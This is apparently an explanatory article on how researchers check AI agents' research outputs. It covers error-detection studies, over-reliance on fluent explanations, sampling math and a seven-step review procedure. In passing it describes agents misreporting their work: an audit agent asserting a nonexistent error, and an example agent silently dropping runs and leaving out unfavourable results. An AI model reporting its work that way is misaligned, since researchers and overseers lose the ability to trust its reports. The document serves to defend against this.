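Goodfire calls the backlog of unchecked agent work "validation debt" and distinguishes two forms. Deep debt builds up when agents write software that people no longer understand and can't change without an agent. Unreviewed experiments create only shallow debt, because researchers can still work on related questions. The debt stays shallow only until someone relies on an unreviewed result. If the team drops method A because of an unchecked slide and the slide is wrong, the mistake affects every later experiment.

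Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly. In it, Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the company's Co-Scientist agent, notes that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole document. His point applies equally to reports, though most of the paper's examples involve laboratory work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) likewise argues that the scarce resource in research is the attention needed to decide which results to trust.

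Two studies give a rough idea of how long checking by hand takes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of research papers, or about 9.5 minutes each. In the other study, members of the public had a much simpler task, and took about 46 seconds to check a fact against a short article. At those rates, checking 100 numbers would take between about 77 minutes and 16 hours.

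### How well people find errors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight people one hour each to find errors in a paper about an agent's work on protein mutations. The researchers had planted claims that misrepresented the agent's code or logs. All eight people received the paper and the code. Four also received the full record of the agent's work and an audit agent, a language model that answers questions about that record.

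| | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Some of the unmatched reports may describe real errors that nobody planted. The groups were also tiny, and the researchers were testing their own system. Still, the first group's result suggests that reading a paper and its code for an hour may not be enough to find the errors. The audit agent also reported a numerical error that didn't exist, and withdrew the claim only after a participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

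Warnings and bonuses don't make people reliable reviewers either. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of sales data, described in plain language. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered the three best reviewers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

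In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided each analysis into separate steps. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed the problem in the new format, compared with five of ten in the original. When Virk and Liu also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a short list of steps helps a reviewer more than additional technical detail does.

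Subject experts also miss errors, especially small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts detected 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. An error like 72.4 instead of 71.8 on a slide is the hardest kind to spot by eye, because both values are plausible.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten biologists used an agent to analyse their own tissue images. They glanced at results 104 times and inspected them closely 75 times. They also looked at a built-in AI reviewer's checks 17 times, 13 of them only briefly. All ten said that an explanation and code were not enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see, and all went back to the images.

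A researcher who goes back to the data can still misjudge it. One biologist saw unusually large cells and decided that they were normal for the tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries. The biologist later named large cells as a reason to question a result. The study counted what participants did but didn't measure how often they were right.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) had already found that some analysts start by checking the data and others by checking the procedure. The study is mainly of historical interest because its 22 participants checked the output of much earlier systems.

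### Over-reliance on fluent answers

The way an agent supports its answer affects how critically people check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

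The last column below is a calculation from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

A perfect reviewer would have accepted 70 per cent of the answers. People who saw the model's explanations worked fastest and missed more than half of the errors, yet felt as confident as the others. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so more neutral explanations might do less harm. Even so, a researcher checking a mean should ask the agent for the rows of data used to calculate it before asking for an explanation.

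Shaw and Nave tested reliance on AI more broadly in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 people in three experiments. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

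PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that pay and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong AI advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. In a separate experiment with a model that was usually wrong, payment raised accuracy only from 9 to 16 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for people without AI, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. These experiments used puzzles rather than research analyses, and a researcher knows more about the subject than the participants did. But a researcher reviewing slides rarely gets immediate feedback on whether a judgement was right.

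A document that looks finished may also discourage users from questioning it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced output such as code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. These differences are small, and some users may have checked the output outside the conversation.

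### What a spot check can show

Suppose a report contains 100 numbers, five of them wrong, and a researcher checks ten at random. The chance that the first is correct is 95/100. If it is, 94 of the remaining 99 are correct, and so on. The chance that all ten are correct is:

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The researcher would therefore miss all five errors 58 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error.

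| Numbers checked (of 100) | 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 95% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | over 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |
| 95 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Checking ten results is enough to expose a very bad report, but it is much less useful for confirming that a report is good. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, about a quarter of the reported results lacked proper support. At that rate, ten checks would almost always find a problem.

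If n random checks of a long report find no error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of wrong numbers is roughly 3/n. If a share p of the numbers is wrong, the chance of n clean checks is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean checks therefore give a bound of about 10 per cent, and 60 give about 5 per cent. The rule is too cautious for short reports. After 45 clean checks in a report of 100 numbers, it gives a bound of nearly seven errors, although the exact calculation already rules out five or more at the same confidence level.

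Both calculations assume that the researcher recognises every wrong number they check. If they recognise only a share d, the bound becomes about 3/(dn). With the 41 per cent detection rate from the explanation group, 30 checks that find no errors would give a bound of 24 per cent instead of 10. A few careful comparisons with the source can therefore give a tighter bound than many quick looks.

The sample also has to be random. A spreadsheet can pick the numbers to check, but the agent that wrote the report shouldn't. Checking suspicious numbers is useful too, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to those checks.

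A researcher should check every number that the conclusion depends on, and use random sampling only for the rest. If only one of 100 numbers in an analysis is wrong and it is the headline figure, ten random checks will miss it nine times out of ten. A three-slide deck may have few enough numbers to check them all.

### Seven checks in order

In the invented project, the agent has delivered a slide that says "Method B improves accuracy by 0.4 points", with a chart of two bars. The researcher can check it as follows:

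1. Write down the question and metric before opening the slides. Here the question is whether method B has a higher final test accuracy than method A, averaged over seeds. This step targets answers to a different question, such as one that uses validation accuracy or each run's best value.
2. Compare the run list with the tracker. The team planned ten runs and the tracker has ten, but the agent used eight. The researcher finds the line of code that dropped two, then reads their logs to see why they crashed. This step targets missing, duplicated and wrongly excluded runs.
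3. Recompute the main result from the raw values, without the agent's script or summary. Copying the eight accuracies into a spreadsheet is enough. This targets bugs and wrong statistics, such as a single seed's accuracy in place of the mean. Repeating the calculation with the crashed runs shows how much depends on the exclusion.
4. Trace every number on the main slide to its source. The 0.4 comes from two means, and each mean comes from named runs. This targets misattributed numbers. An automatic checker can shorten the work in a long report, but a person should still check whole numbers, such as the number of runs.
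5. Compare the figure with the data. The bars should match the recomputed means, the axis shouldn't exaggerate the gap, and the caption should define any error bars. This step targets wrong columns and misleading designs. The researcher should also look at the individual runs, because a mean can describe them badly.
6. Ask what else the agent tried. The answer should list every run, filter, metric and test, and the researcher should compare it with the log and scripts. The log might show that the agent also averaged all five B runs and left that result out. This step targets selective reporting.
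7. Compare the wording with the uncertainty. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't justify "improves". This step targets overstated conclusions.

*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes an agent that uses charts mainly to check whether a statistic represents the data. Plotting all five B runs, for example, would show that none scored close to their mean of 69.1.

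The checks that can invalidate the most work come first. If one fails, the researcher should stop, have the error corrected and resume from that step, because the correction may change later numbers. In the invented project, the researcher pauses the review at the run list until the team knows why two runs crashed.

The researcher should choose the size of the random sample in advance and stop sampling if all the numbers in it are correct. One wrong number is a reason to check every other number from the same script or table. A second wrong number with a different cause is a reason to send back the whole report. The review ends when all seven checks have passed and the sample has no wrong numbers.

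### Evidence for the procedure

Measurements support most of these checks. The wrong tables in the marketplace study and the dropped data in the neuroscience study are reasons to check the run list, and the boundary error in the clinical analysis is a reason to recompute the main result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results support tracing, and the chart benchmarks support comparing the figure with the data. Asking what else the agent tried is useful because Virk and Liu's human participants and the AI systems in Litvak's test often overlooked omissions. The two unpublished-paper experiments support checking the wording.

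The studies cited here show that these errors occur, but none tests the whole seven-step procedure, so they don't show how many errors a person would catch by following it. The advice to write down the question first, the order of the steps and the rule about a second error are based on judgement. The sample sizes are calculated, but how much error to tolerate is also a matter of judgement.

### How much to check for each use

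A private look at a result doesn't need the same effort as a publication. These levels are suggestions:

| Use | Checks on the main result | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Private look | Question and metric, run list, quick recalculation | None |
| Group meeting | All seven steps for the main slide | 10 at random |
| Costly decision | All seven steps for every result behind the decision, plus an independent rerun | 60 at random, or all if there are fewer |
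| Publication | The same, repeated by a second person | All in the main text and tables, and 60 at random from any appendix |

If a researcher checks ten items before a group meeting and finds no errors, the deck's error rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, so ten checks are useful only for catching a badly flawed deck. If the researcher makes a slide for private use and later pastes it into a message to the group, it needs the same checks as a slide for a group meeting.

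*Agentic AI in Research*, part of the Kempner Institute's engineering handbook at Harvard, advises researchers to link each claim to its evidence from the start, read the code behind a reported result, and keep the prompts, data versions, seeds and tool outputs. It also says researchers are responsible for anything they publish or act on.

The handbook puts more weight on prevention. It recommends review points between the stages of a project, so a researcher could approve the run list before the agent draws anything. That usually takes less work than finding the wrong runs in a finished deck. It also advises giving agents more freedom only when the task is well defined and the stakes are low. A team can follow this advice and still use the table above to decide how much a person checks afterwards.

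According to the handbook, a more capable and autonomous agent needs more careful review. A better agent should make fewer mistakes, but rare errors are harder to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error among 100 numbers, a researcher needs to check 95 of them at random if one is wrong, compared with 45 if five are wrong. The handbook doesn't specify how many numbers to check or when to stop, so a research group that adopts it has to set those limits itself.
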